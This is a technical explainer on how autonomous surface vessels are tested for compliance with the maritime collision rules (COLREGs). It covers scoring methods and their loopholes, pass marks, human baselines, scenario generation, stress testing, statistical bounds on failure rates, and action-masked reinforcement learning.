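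The weights add up to 13, so the overall score is

$$\frac{\text{sum of the first eight marks}+3\times\text{minimum range}+2\times\text{bow crossing}}{13}$$

A mark of zero for lateness, minimum range or bow crossing automatically reduces the whole score to zero.

Two simulated crossings, which use a basic "if-then" program and idealised sensors, illustrate the method. In both, own ship is the give-way vessel and should stay 2 miles away from the other vessel.

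In the first run, own ship turns back and forth and changes speed several times before it passes behind the other vessel at 1.89 miles, and it scores 0.74. In the second, it makes one obvious turn, keeps its speed and passes behind at 1.97 miles, and it scores 0.99. Both runs break the 2-mile limit, but this lowers the first score by only about 0.013 and the second by about 0.003, so the rest of the difference must come from the other marks. Heistand and Payne attribute it to the repeated course and speed changes, which could confuse the other crew. If the two runs were successive versions of the software, the developer could see from the separate marks that the steering and speed logic had improved and nothing else had got worse.

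However, the published formula cannot produce the score of 0.99. A ship that keeps its speed gets no marks for the size of its speed change, which limits its overall score to 12/13, or 0.92. The scoring software must treat constant speed differently, perhaps by ignoring that metric when the ship has turned. Other testers would need to know how to reproduce this treatment to obtain the same scores.

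Heistand and Payne list what their method leaves out:

- safe speed, since they assume that the vessel's speed is safe when the encounter begins
- manoeuvres in extremis, which need a separate evaluation
- encounters with several vessels, and the special circumstances covered by Rule 2
- restricted visibility, lights, shapes and sound signals
- radio calls between bridges
- fixed hazards, whether or not they are on the chart

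They also designed their sea tests to separate the software's decisions from other influences. They chose days with light winds and low waves, kept other traffic out of the test, and started the vessels far enough apart for the software to track the target reliably. This makes it easier to compare two versions, but a high score in such a test is no evidence about performance in rough weather or among fishing boats. (For encounters with several ships in confined waters, *Good Seamanship Score Quantification in Complex and Congested Waterways* offers a score that includes the risk of running aground.)

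### Can good marks make up for a broken rule?

In a weighted average they can. The published formula gives some odd results if someone uses it to measure legality.

*A near miss can score higher than a safe pass.* A ship that passes 200 metres behind the target and gets full marks for everything else scores 0.78. The ship that wove about but stayed 1.89 miles away scored 0.74. A ship automatically fails on minimum range only if the distance is exactly zero. If testers measure between the two ships' recorded positions, even a collision might not count as a failure, because the positioning antennas would still be metres apart.

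*Doing nothing scores fairly well.* Suppose own ship should give way in the crossing with a CPA of 0.71 miles, but holds its course and speed. It gets no marks for the size of its changes and about a third of the marks for distance. But it gets full marks for making no unnecessary changes, showing no indecision and arriving on time. It also passes behind the target, so it should lose nothing for bow crossing. Its total is 0.70, slightly less than the score of the ship that gave way clumsily.

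The formula scores the size of a course change but not its direction. When two ships meet head-on, an early 30-degree turn to port gets the same mark as one to starboard, although Rule 14 requires a turn to starboard. If the other ship follows the rule, the two turns bring the ships towards each other.

A stand-on vessel that correctly holds its course and speed earns no marks for the size of a course or speed change, so it cannot score more than 0.85.

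Despite these results, the method is still useful for its intended purpose. A developer who runs the same encounter on two versions of the software can learn a lot from the separate marks. Heistand and Payne warn that the metrics are not a complete measure of COLREGs compliance, and they do not set a pass mark. A buyer or regulator would be wrong to take a score of 0.85 to mean that the vessel was 85 per cent compliant.

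Averaging over many encounters causes the same difficulty. If a vessel handles 99 encounters perfectly and turns the wrong way in the hundredth, its average could still be 0.99, even though a court examining the hundredth encounter would not give the vessel credit for the others.

Krasowski and Althoff rank the rules so that good performance on a lower-ranked rule cannot compensate for a breach of a higher-ranked one, although someone still has to choose the order. A regulator could also combine pass/fail conditions with a score. To pass, the vessel would have to meet a few conditions in every encounter, such as keeping a minimum distance and turning in the permitted direction. The tester would then use the score to compare the manoeuvres that passed.

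Developers can also tune software to a score. Tengesdal and Johansen propose using the results of their evaluation to adjust or train collision-avoidance systems. Müller and colleagues train software on encounters in which it breaks formal versions of the rules. Tuning improves the software if the score rewards the right behaviour, but it also exploits any gaps in the score. Müller and colleagues include only the three rules under which the vessel gives way, so their training has no formal rule that rewards standing on correctly.

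Under Heistand and Payne's published formula, a developer could raise the score for most avoiding turns by adding an unnecessary 5-knot change of speed. This would complicate the manoeuvre but add as much as 0.07 to its score, even after the small penalty for slowing down and speeding up again. Testers can guard against this by keeping some encounters secret and by scoring the same tracks with a second method that the developer has not used. A mariner should also look at the tracks. Zaccone, Donnarumma and Martelli (2024) designed the metrics in *A structured metric approach to compare marine collision avoidance algorithms* to help a human evaluator judge compliance.

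### Where to set the pass mark

*The AMC Test for Maritime Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Bonser, 2024) describes a proposed test from the Australian Maritime College with 80 simulator scenarios, covering the open sea, restricted visibility, coastal waters and complex navigation. The software attempts each scenario with three ships of different sizes and either passes or fails, with no grades. The minimum distances come from what people in the industry said about current practice.

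| Length of test ship | Required CPA (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| 250 metres | 2.0 |
| 150 metres | 1.5 |
| 50 metres | 1.0 |

The crossing at 0.71 miles would fail for all three ships. In the sample scenario, a crossing, the ship must also act 12 minutes ahead. Only two of the seven items on the sample checklist, distance and time, have a number. An examiner has to judge the rest, including whether the action was "bold and obvious" and whether it was at all ambiguous, so the final verdict is less exact than it looks.

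A small change to a limit can also change whether a vessel passes. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), a simulated tanker complied with the formal traffic rules in 85 per cent of its runs. Allowing 15 more seconds for the manoeuvre raised the figure to 92 per cent. If a regulator had required 90 per cent, the tanker would have passed only with the extra time.

Designers also have to choose these numbers when they set up the software. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) point out in *COLREG 2* that the settings for avoiding close-quarters situations may differ between algorithms. A common pass mark would at least limit how much those settings could differ.

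### The competent mariner as a standard

Heistand and Payne suggest deriving the pass mark from human performance. The US Navy trains its ship handlers at the Surface Warfare School, where instructors grade them in simulators. The plan has three steps:

1. Adjust the scoring method until its results correlate with the instructors' grades.
2. Use it to score a large number of certified ship handlers from the school's simulator data.
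3. Run the software through the same scenarios and see where it falls in the distribution of human scores.

This is a proposal for future work, and the paper reports no results from it. It would give practical meaning to the phrase "as good as a competent mariner" and could help a flag state decide what the MASS Code's comparison with a "conventional ship" means for navigation.

Somebody would still have to decide which mariner to use as the standard. If the software had to match the median certified ship handler, half of all certified handlers would fail the same test. If it only had to match the weakest certified handler, the standard might be too low, especially because a programming error could affect every ship that runs the software, whereas an officer who misjudges a certain kind of crossing endangers one ship at a time.

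The first step also assumes that instructors grade consistently. *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* warns that expert assessment of simulator trainees is subjective and that biases make it less reliable. If the instructors are biased, a scoring method that correlates well with their grades will reproduce the bias.

Experts also disagree about the substance, as the masters and mates did in L. He's questionnaire. Courts have disagreed about whether to blame a stand-on vessel for turning to port in extremis for a vessel on its port side. Heistand and Payne report that most rulings did not blame the stand-on vessel, but some treated the turn as a contributing cause of the collision.

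Custom can even conflict with the rules. Woerner and colleagues mention the "Law of Gross Tonnage", the informal practice of small craft keeping out of the way of large ships even when they have the right to stand on. They think autonomous vessels should respect such customs. A tester who applied Rule 17 strictly would penalise a small USV for giving way like this, though an instructor might praise it.

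The Navy could cheaply measure how closely its instructors agree on ordinary encounters by asking several of them to grade the same recorded runs independently. If their grades for the same run differed by more than the gap in scores between two versions of the software, the Navy could not tell from the grades which version was better.

### How well do human crews comply?

A human standard also requires evidence of what crews do. AIS records contain a great deal of it, but they are hard to interpret. When Krasowski and Althoff checked their formal rules against recorded traffic in three US coastal areas, they were testing the formulas as well as the crews. A ship that violates a formula may have broken the law. But its officers may have agreed on a different manoeuvre by radio or been avoiding a small boat without AIS, or the formula's threshold may be wrong.

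Fraunhofer CML's *AIS-based Collision Avoidance Behaviour Assessment* (2025) gives a compliance rate for one cargo ship, the *Weser Stahl*, over almost all of 2023. The German research centre's software found 120 encounters to which the COLREGs applied. It classified five, about 4 per cent, as non-compliant and attributed each to the other ship. There were no near misses.

The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and unusual. Of the 120 encounters, 112 were overtakings, eight were crossings and none were head-on. The *Weser Stahl* had to give way only 20 times. A crew that failed to comply in one such encounter out of ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 without a fault.

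Recorded traffic can also show how crews manoeuvre when they do follow the rules. In 782 encounters off Norway between 2018 and 2021 in which the give-way vessel took suitable avoiding action, crews typically acted early and turned only a little. In crossings, they began to manoeuvre an average of 41 minutes before the predicted closest approach and passed about half a mile apart on average. In head-on encounters, 99 per cent of the turns were smaller than 30 degrees, and two-thirds were between 5 and 15 degrees. Only 27 of the 782 ships changed speed by more than about 2 knots.

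These crews would do badly under some of the scoring methods. Nearly all the head-on turns fall short of the 30 degrees that both Woerner and colleagues and Heistand and Payne treat as clearly visible, and the average crossing distance is half what the Australian test requires of its smallest ship. This is partly because many of the encounters took place near land, where ships have less room. A small turn made early can also achieve the same CPA as a large one made late, though it may not be "readily apparent", as Rule 8 requires. A regulator therefore has to decide whether software should copy what crews normally do or follow the rule more strictly.

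### Does human error cause 75 to 96 per cent of accidents?

Supporters of autonomous ships often argue that human performance is a low standard to beat because human error causes 75 to 96 per cent of maritime accidents. Bonser repeats the figure and cites a 2020 paper by Perera about deep learning in ship navigation, so Bonser is a second-hand source at best. A similar figure, 80 per cent, is much older, and some writers attribute it to a British research board in 1976. Wróbel (2021) investigated where the 80 per cent came from and calls it a myth in the paper's title, *Searching for the origins of the myth*.

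Even if the range is accurate, it supports much less than people usually claim. People do most of the work on a crewed ship, so investigators can find a human mistake somewhere in most accidents. The figure does not count accidents that crews prevented, such as when an officer noticed that another ship was not giving way. It also does not estimate how many accidents software would cause. Without an officer of the watch, programmers, maintenance staff and remote operators can still make mistakes.

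Evidence about rule-breaking is more relevant to testing. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 513 collisions in which COLREGs violations were the largest contributing factor. According to Bonser, 56 per cent of major collisions involve a violation. To judge how much violations raise the risk of collision, we also need to know how common they are in encounters that end safely. If the *Weser Stahl*'s 4 per cent were typical, an encounter with a violation would be about 30 times as likely to end in a major collision as one without. The true ratio may be much lower, because investigators examine a collision far more closely than software examines a routine AIS track, and so find more violations. Even a ratio of 10 would be a strong reason to test whether autonomous vessels follow the rules, though it would not show that they follow them better than people do.

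## How are test encounters chosen, and how many are enough?

A vessel's score depends on which encounters it faces in testing. Software that turns correctly for a single ship dead ahead might still fail when a second ship is overtaking the vessel at the same time, and testers will miss that failure if they never stage the encounter. They therefore need a way to choose encounters and to decide when they have run enough.

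### What a scenario contains

A scenario is everything a simulator needs to run one encounter. Tengesdal and Johansen publish a sample file for their simulator that sets the chart, the start and end times, and a time step of a tenth of a second. For own ship, it gives the starting position, course, speed, size and maximum turn rate, and lists the sensors and their errors. Own ship in the sample is a 10-metre boat that receives AIS messages from up to 3 kilometres away, with a typical position error of about 5 metres. Other simulators add wind, waves and current, which affect how a ship turns and stops.

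The file has separate settings for the true sensor error and the estimate of that error that own ship's tracking software uses. In the sample they are equal, so the software's estimate is exactly right. A real tracker's estimate can be wrong, and a tester can imitate this by giving the two settings different values.

The target ship's behaviour matters as much as its position. A target can follow its route without reacting to other ships, or it can run its own collision-avoidance software. Tengesdal and Johansen criticise studies in which every target keeps a constant course and speed, because real ships in danger often manoeuvre. A target that doesn't react is reasonable when own ship must give way in a crossing, since the target should hold its course. In a head-on encounter both ships should turn, so a target that doesn't react breaks the rules.

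A small change in the target's bearing can change which rule applies. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) notes that studies have used both 5 and 15 degrees either side of the bow as the limit for a head-on encounter. Suppose two ships of equal speed are 5 miles apart on a collision course, with the target 2 degrees to port of own ship's bow. Under either limit this is a head-on encounter, and own ship must turn to starboard. If the target were about 640 metres further to port, at 6 degrees off the bow, and still on a collision course, own ship would still have to turn under the 15-degree limit, but under the 5-degree limit the encounter would be a crossing with the target to port, and own ship would have to hold its course.

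The labels on test cases can therefore be misleading. Tengesdal and Johansen's example generates head-on encounters by drawing the target's course at random from within 10 degrees of exactly opposite. Half of those encounters would not count as head-on under Krasowski and Althoff's 5-degree limit. A tester should run cases on both sides of each boundary and check which rule the scoring software applied.

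### Hand-written cases and recorded traffic

The simplest method is to write the cases by hand. In the MIT thesis *Methods for Testing COLREGS Compliance in Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Molina (2024) draws test cases from past collisions, navigational incidents and expert knowledge, and designs them to be simple to stage in the real world. Researchers also reuse a standard set that Imazu, a Japanese researcher, published in 1987. Using the same cases makes systems easier to compare.

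Hand-written cases are easy to explain to a regulator, and each has a known purpose. However, they include only the dangers their writers thought of, and developers can tune their software to a published set. Researchers can also be tempted to conclude too much from them. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* calls its method "robust" after testing it on two encounters, one head-on and one multi-vessel, both adapted from Imazu's set.

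Testers can instead take encounters from AIS records, which show how ships really move, but most traffic is uneventful. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* uses 49 critical encounters, in which ships' paths crossed and the ships came close together. The researchers filtered about 30 gigabytes of data, a month of traffic off the US coast, to find them.

Encounters with several ships are even rarer. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, Kargén and Varró, 2025) examined a public benchmark based on AIS data from US waters. The benchmark contained 3,222 scenes with two vessels, 72 with three, 4 with four, and none with more. Only 31 per cent of the two-vessel scenes, and none of the larger ones, represented a situation the COLREGs cover.

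A recorded track also includes the crew's response to the original encounter. If a tester replaces one of the ships with own ship and replays the other, the replayed ship will still repeat the maneuvers its crew made to avoid the original vessel. The software under test may then get credit for a safe passing distance that the human crew created.

Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026), in *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, try to generate more dangerous encounters while keeping the realism of AIS data. They trained a neural network on a year of traffic in the Singapore Strait, with 1,094 tracks on one route and 2,310 on another, and used it to generate 1,000 new tracks for each route. To build crossing and head-on encounters, they paired 192 tracks from one route with 192 from the other and shifted their timing by up to five minutes either way, in steps of 30 seconds. This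 gave about 774,000 combinations for each type of encounter. They kept those that brought the ships within 0.05 nautical miles (about 90 metres) of each other and met further conditions on CPA, TCPA and angle.

The method produces many near-collisions, but the generated ships do not react to each other, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not fully capture interactive behaviour. The test window is also short, opening only 100 seconds before the closest approach, when a ship making 6.5 knots has less than 0.2 miles left to travel. Crews off Norway typically gave way in crossings about 40 minutes ahead, so a tester using these scenarios to check for "early" action would need to start judging the vessel much sooner.

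### Generated scenes

Frey and colleagues generate scenes without using recorded traffic. Every target must be within visibility range of own ship and on a collision course with it, and no two targets within range of each other may be on a collision course. They compared two ways of finding positions and speeds that meet these conditions. *Rejection sampling* draws vessels at random and discards the scenes that do not fit. A *genetic search* starts with a set of imperfect scenes, keeps those closest to meeting the conditions, and varies them until one fits.

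| Vessels | Genetic search: median time | Genetic search: relevant scenes | Rejection sampling: median time | Rejection sampling: relevant scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 94% | 0.1 s | 95% |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 87% | 11 s | 89% |
| 4 | 0.8 s | 82% | Timed out | 84% |
| 5 | 2.3 s | 77% | Timed out | None generated |
| 6 | 7.6 s | 68% | Timed out | None generated |

With four vessels, rejection sampling succeeded in only 9 per cent of attempts. The genetic search always produced a scene, but the scenes were not necessarily varied. To measure variety, Frey and colleagues listed every relevant combination of duties, such as crossing one ship while overtaking another, and counted how many the generated scenes covered. Coverage fell for both methods as the number of vessels rose.

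Own ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another in 39 per cent of the three-vessel scenes from the genetic search and 60 per cent of the four-vessel ones. These scenes were ambiguous, and a tester has no agreed right answer to score them against. Requiring that targets not be on a collision course with each other also excludes some hard cases, such as a target that turns into own ship's path to avoid a third vessel.

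The generator also found what Frey and colleagues call a missing rule, where two ships are on a collision course but each has the other on its port side, so Rule 15 requires neither to give way. This can happen when the test counts a near miss as a collision or allows for the size of a large ship. It cannot happen to two points on an exact collision course, because one always has the other to starboard unless they meet dead ahead or astern. Software that looks only for a matching encounter type might do nothing in this situation.

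### Searching for failures

Generated scenes are valid tests, but competent software will pass most of them. An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to decide which encounter to try next. Tengesdal and Johansen describe one that Torben and colleagues (2022) developed for collision-avoidance systems. It relies on a robustness score, which is negative when a track breaks a rule.

1. The tester chooses which features of the encounter to vary, such as the target's starting bearing and speed, and the range of each.
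2. The simulator runs a few cases, and the software computes the robustness of each track.
3. The software fits a *Gaussian process* to the results. This statistical model predicts the robustness of cases nobody has run, and says how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar encounters have similar results.
4. The software picks the next case where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high.
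5. The simulator runs that case, and the software refits the model. The search ends when it finds a failure, or when the model is confident, to a level set in advance, that the vessel passes throughout the chosen ranges.

Suppose, for example, that the tester varies only the target's bearing and has run two cases, which gave a robustness of +0.5 miles at 20 degrees and +0.2 miles at 60 degrees. Before any runs, the model's estimate was 0.3 miles for every bearing, with a standard deviation of 0.4 miles. The model uses the common "squared exponential" formula with a length scale of 10 degrees, so it treats bearings more than about 20 degrees apart as nearly unrelated. A simple way to choose the next case is to subtract two standard deviations from the prediction at each bearing and run the case with the lowest result.

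| Bearing | Predicted robustness | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 0.48 | 0.19 | +0.10 |
| 40° | 0.31 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| 55° | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.16 |

The software would test a bearing of 40 degrees next. The model predicts a comfortable pass there, but the nearest results are 20 degrees away. The search could stop once the last column was positive for every bearing in the range.

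The assumption that similar encounters give similar results is weakest where the rules change. At the boundary between head-on and crossing, a vessel that holds its course can go from a clear violation to full compliance within a degree. Predictions from a model that assumes smooth changes may be too certain there, so the tester should search each type of encounter separately. The number of features also limits the method, because ten values each for two features make 100 combinations, but ten values each for six make a million. Tengesdal and Johansen note that the study does not discuss how the method performs in more complex scenarios, and that it leaves out fixed obstacles and uncertainty about the other ships' movements.

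Müller and colleagues search over the target's steering and speed as well. They first look for an encounter in which own ship must give way, then change the target's movements to make own ship's response as poor as possible. The target must obey its own traffic rules throughout. This matters because almost any ship will eventually collide with a faster one that is trying to hit it, and such a collision is little evidence of whether own ship followed the COLREGs.

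*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Lee's *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation and earns rewards for causing failures, especially likely ones. The method does not need access to the system's code, so a regulator could use it on commercial software.

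Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues built a version for ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Their program steers two target ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. Its reward rises when the targets head towards own ship and falls when they turn abruptly. After training on 100 traffic situations, it caused own ship to collide in 68 of them, compared with 58 and 54 for two other learning methods. Over five repeated trainings, the three methods averaged 67, 65 and 52 collisions, so the gap between the best two is small. Each training generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

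The collision count is high partly because Sitorus and colleagues kept the system under test simple. It responds to a target by halving the throttle and turning a fixed angle to starboard, and it handles only one target at a time, so it is vulnerable when two ships converge on it. The program also rewards interception and, unlike Müller and colleagues' search, does not require the targets to obey the COLREGs. An expert would have to review each of the 68 collisions to decide whether own ship could reasonably have avoided it.

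### From simulation to the water

The encounters a tester can use depend on how much of the test is real.

| Method | What is real | What it adds | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | The collision-avoidance software | Thousands of encounters, including collisions | Any error in sensing or ship handling that nobody modelled |
| Bridge simulator | The software and the people | How crews interpret a manoeuvre, and how operators take over | Real radar and cameras, and how people behave when the danger is real |
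| Real vessel, simulated traffic | The vessel, its engines and the weather | Near-collisions with real ship handling | Failure to detect other ships |
| Trial on the water | Everything | Detection and tracking of real ships | Near-collisions, which are too dangerous to stage, and rare events |

Simulation is much faster than testing on the water. Tengesdal and Johansen's simulator takes about 4.5 seconds on a laptop to generate, run and score a two-ship encounter lasting 500 seconds, so 3,000 encounters would take under four hours. If each encounter on the water took half an hour, 3,000 would take 188 eight-hour days, even without breaks to reposition the ships.

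At sea, testers also have to stop a run when it becomes dangerous. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, by Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel, points out that nobody then knows whether the vessel would have recovered. Their team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) avoided this problem by sending a real boat, the *Sally*, to meet a ship that existed only in a simulator. The simulator received the boat's position with a delay of about 0.27 seconds and sent back radar tracks and AIS reports of the simulated ship.

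The tested product was a "market-ready" track control system with a collision-avoidance function. In a head-on encounter with a target that held its course, the boat began to turn away, tried to return to its route too soon, and turned a full circle. The team stopped that run early because the boat was approaching harbour structures. In another run, the target correctly turned to starboard, but the system returned to its route while the target was still close. This created a second head-on encounter, and the boat turned two full circles before the target had passed.

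The published turn rates, up to almost 350 degrees per second, are not believable for a boat and may come from headings jumping between 359 and 0 degrees. The failure is still clear from the recorded tracks. These few runs were enough to show that the product did not comply with Rules 8 and 14, but a few successful runs would have been very little evidence that it did.

The test could not show whether the *Sally* would have noticed a real ship, because the simulator supplied finished radar tracks and so skipped the step of picking a target out of a noisy radar picture. The same problem applies to any simulation that gives the vessel under test the target's true position. If the real tracker loses one small boat in 200, the vessel could still have a perfect record in such a simulator. Testers can measure detection errors at sea, by distance, weather and type of vessel, and add them to the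 simulator. But they will underestimate any error that their trials did not produce, such as a camera blinded by a low sun.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a vessel fails in a fraction $p$ of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

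$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95 per cent upper bound because any higher true failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

| Encounters without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7% |
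| 49 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The tugboat in Dietrich and colleagues' pool had no collisions in 40 encounters, which supports, at best, a collision rate below 7 per cent. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports correct behaviour in all 100 runs of each of three encounter types, so the failure rate for each type could still be as high as 3 per cent. The runs varied only slightly, so this bound applies to a narrow set of encounters.

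One failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. The tester would need about 4,700 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters may not be good enough. At that rate, a fleet of 100 ships, each with about 120 encounters a year like the *Weser Stahl*, would have 12 failures a year. Most might be late turns that did no harm. But if "failure" means a collision, and the standard is one collision in 200 ship-years, the limit is 1 in 24,000 encounters. Supporting a claim that a system meets that limit would take 72,000 runs without a collision. Simulating them would take about four days on Tengesdal and Johansen's laptop, but running that many at sea would be impractical.

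### Independent and representative encounters

The formula applies only to independent encounters. If a simulator has no random element, running the same case 3,000 times gives the same evidence as running it once. Sun and colleagues' 774,000 combinations come from only 384 tracks, so a tester could not count them as 774,000 independent encounters.

The encounters must also represent the traffic the ship will meet. The *Weser Stahl* had no head-on encounters, so a vessel that always turned the wrong way when meeting a ship head-on could have had a perfect record on the same route. Even a properly random sample can miss rare conditions. If a vessel always fails in a situation that arises once in 2,000 encounters, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without facing that situation.

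The inference does not hold for cases found by search, because they are selected for difficulty. Sitorus and colleagues' 68 collisions in 100 do not mean that the system would collide in 68 per cent of real encounters. Similarly, 3,000 searched cases without a failure would not show that the failure rate in real traffic is below 1 in 1,000. They might be stronger evidence than 3,000 ordinary encounters if the search was good, or weaker if it concentrated on the wrong cases, and the formula does not account for the quality of the search. Hand-picked cases have the same problem, and the developer may already have fixed the software to pass them.

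Testers who deliberately include extra dangerous encounters can correct for this if they know how common each kind of encounter is in real traffic. Suppose dangerous encounters make up 1 per cent of real traffic but half of a set of 1,000 tests, and the vessel fails five of the 500 dangerous tests and none of the 500 ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 0.5 per cent. The vessel failed 1 per cent of the dangerous tests, and such encounters are 1 per cent of real traffic, so the estimated failure rate in real traffic is only 1 in 10,000. The upper bound is much higher, because even after 500 ordinary runs without a failure, the failure rate in ordinary encounters could still be 0.6 per cent, and they make up 99 per cent of the traffic. The tester would need many more ordinary runs to lower that bound.

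According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), aviation engineers estimate failure rates by drawing large numbers of random encounters from a statistical model of the airspace, and use separate stress tests to find weaknesses. Neither method guarantees performance, since neither covers every possible encounter. Testers could use the same approach for ships, but they would first need an encounter model for each area of operation. As a step towards this, Tengesdal and Johansen describe a study that used AIS data to estimate how often different distances, speeds and bearings occur, though its simulated ships all kept a constant course and speed.

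### Retesting after an update

A clean test record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Heistand and Payne recommend keeping a core set of test cases and repeating them after each update, because a change to one behaviour can have unforeseen effects on others. This practice, called *regression testing*, is good at catching old faults that return. However, the developer knows the cases, so passing them again can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

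Sitorus and colleagues' experiment shows how repeating a test can mislead. They changed the system under test so that it turned to port instead of starboard, then ran the trained program against it again. Collisions fell from 68 to 19 in 100. But when the researchers retrained the program on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 per cent of cases with either one. Much of the apparent improvement in safety had come from testing the new version with a program trained on the old one. A search for failures therefore has to start again, or at least continue, after each update.

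Lee's *differential* form of adaptive stress testing searches directly for cases in which one system fails and another does not. If it searched for cases in which the new version fails and the old one does not, it would find encounters that the update had made worse.

For the failure rate, the simplest solution is to run a fresh random sample, which takes a few hours in simulation. The developer should report every attempt. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. If a developer tests ten such versions, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one finishes without a failure is 40 per cent.

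Sea trials are too expensive to repeat after each update, so testers have to decide which earlier results still apply. If the update changed only the avoidance logic, earlier measurements of how far away the radar detects a small boat should remain valid. The vessel's record in encounters may not, since it could now turn later or approach other ships from angles at which its sensors perform worse. Retraining a single neural network like Waltz and Okhrin's could change its behaviour in every encounter, so testers could rely on little of the earlier record. They could replay recorded sensor data through both versions and compare their decisions, but only up to the point where the new version would have steered differently. After that, the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have detected.

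## Can compliance be guaranteed by design?

Even if a ship completes 3,000 random encounters without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. An alternative to testing is to check each manoeuvre before the ship makes it. A separate program verifies possible manoeuvres against formal rules, and the planner, the part of the collision-avoidance system that chooses manoeuvres, selects only from those that pass. If the verification is sound, the ship cannot break those rules, however poor the planner is.

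Krasowski and Althoff built such a system for a simulated 175-metre container ship. Its planner uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The simulator rewards the network for reaching the destination and penalises it for collisions and delays. The network chooses from about 50 actions, most of which combine an acceleration with a rate of turn. Normally the network would also try bad actions as it learns. *Action masking* prevents this by removing every unverified action before the network chooses, both in training and in use.

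### From rules to permitted actions

The formal rules have a fixed order of priority. Avoiding an imminent collision comes first, then the three give-way rules, which rank equally, and then standing on. A *statechart*, a diagram of the situations a ship can be in and the conditions for moving between them, implements this order.

| State | When own ship enters it | Actions that remain |
|---|---|---|
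| No encounter | No rule applies | All regular actions |
| Stand-on | The target must keep clear | Keep course and speed |
| Head-on, crossing or overtaking (one state each) | Own ship must give way | Verified avoiding manoeuvres |
| Emergency | The target could reach own ship's path within three minutes | The emergency manoeuvre |

Krasowski and Althoff prove that two encounter rules can never apply at once to the same pair of ships, because their conditions exclude each other. For example, two ships cannot be overtaking each other at the same time. They also prove that a ship that obeys the statechart satisfies the rules in their order.

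In a give-way state, the verifier starts with actions that turn the ship at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. It then simulates the manoeuvre, assuming the target keeps its course and speed. The manoeuvre passes if own ship stays clear of an enlarged outline of the target throughout and ends off the collision course. If it fails, the verifier adds another 40 seconds of turning or running straight and tries again, up to a limit of 200 seconds.

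In a crossing or an overtaking, a target that holds its course is doing what the rules require. In an emergency the verifier can't rely on that, so it calculates every position the target could reach in the next three minutes. It assumes a top speed of 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, and an acceleration of at most 0.045 metres per second squared in any direction. After $t$ seconds, the target can be at most $\tfrac12 at^2$ from where it would have been on a straight course:

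$$\tfrac12\times0.045\times60^2=81\ \text{m}\qquad\qquad\tfrac12\times0.045\times180^2=729\ \text{m}$$

The region of possible positions therefore has a radius of about 80 metres after one minute and 730 metres after three, plus an allowance for the hull. An emergency exists if the region touches the position own ship would reach at that time by holding its course and speed.

Under these formulas, the earlier crossing with a CPA of 0.71 miles is not a collision course, and the region never reaches own ship. The mask would therefore allow all the regular actions while own ship held its course.

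In an emergency, own ship normally steers for a point behind the target's stern. If the target is nearly ahead and coming the other way, that course would bring the ships head-on, so own ship turns 90 degrees first. If the target is nearly astern and still some way off, own ship accelerates instead, provided the prediction shows that this will resolve the emergency.

### Masked and unmasked networks

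Krasowski and Althoff compared their "safe" network with two that learned without a mask. The "baseline" network's reward did not include the COLREGs. The "rule-reward" network was also penalised for behaviour that did not comply with them, which is the usual way to teach a network the rules. They trained ten copies of each network and tested them on 600 constructed encounters and on the 49 critical encounters from AIS records.

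| Network | Mask | Reached goal (constructed) | Collided (constructed) | Violations per run (constructed) | Reached goal (recorded) | Collided (recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% |
| Rule-reward | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| Baseline | Added after training | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 78.3% | 0 |
| Rule-reward | Added after training | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 82.4% | 0 |
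| Safe | Throughout | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 0 |

Adding the rules to the reward reduced violations only slightly, while the mask eliminated them. The violation count rises with every ten-second step in which a stand-on vessel breaks its duty, so one long breach counts several times. In the constructed encounters, the rule-reward network's collision rate was 2.85 per cent, or about 170 collisions in 6,000 runs, which is convincingly different from zero. In the recorded encounters, its rate of 0.41 per cent represents only two collisions in 490 runs, too few to show a difference.

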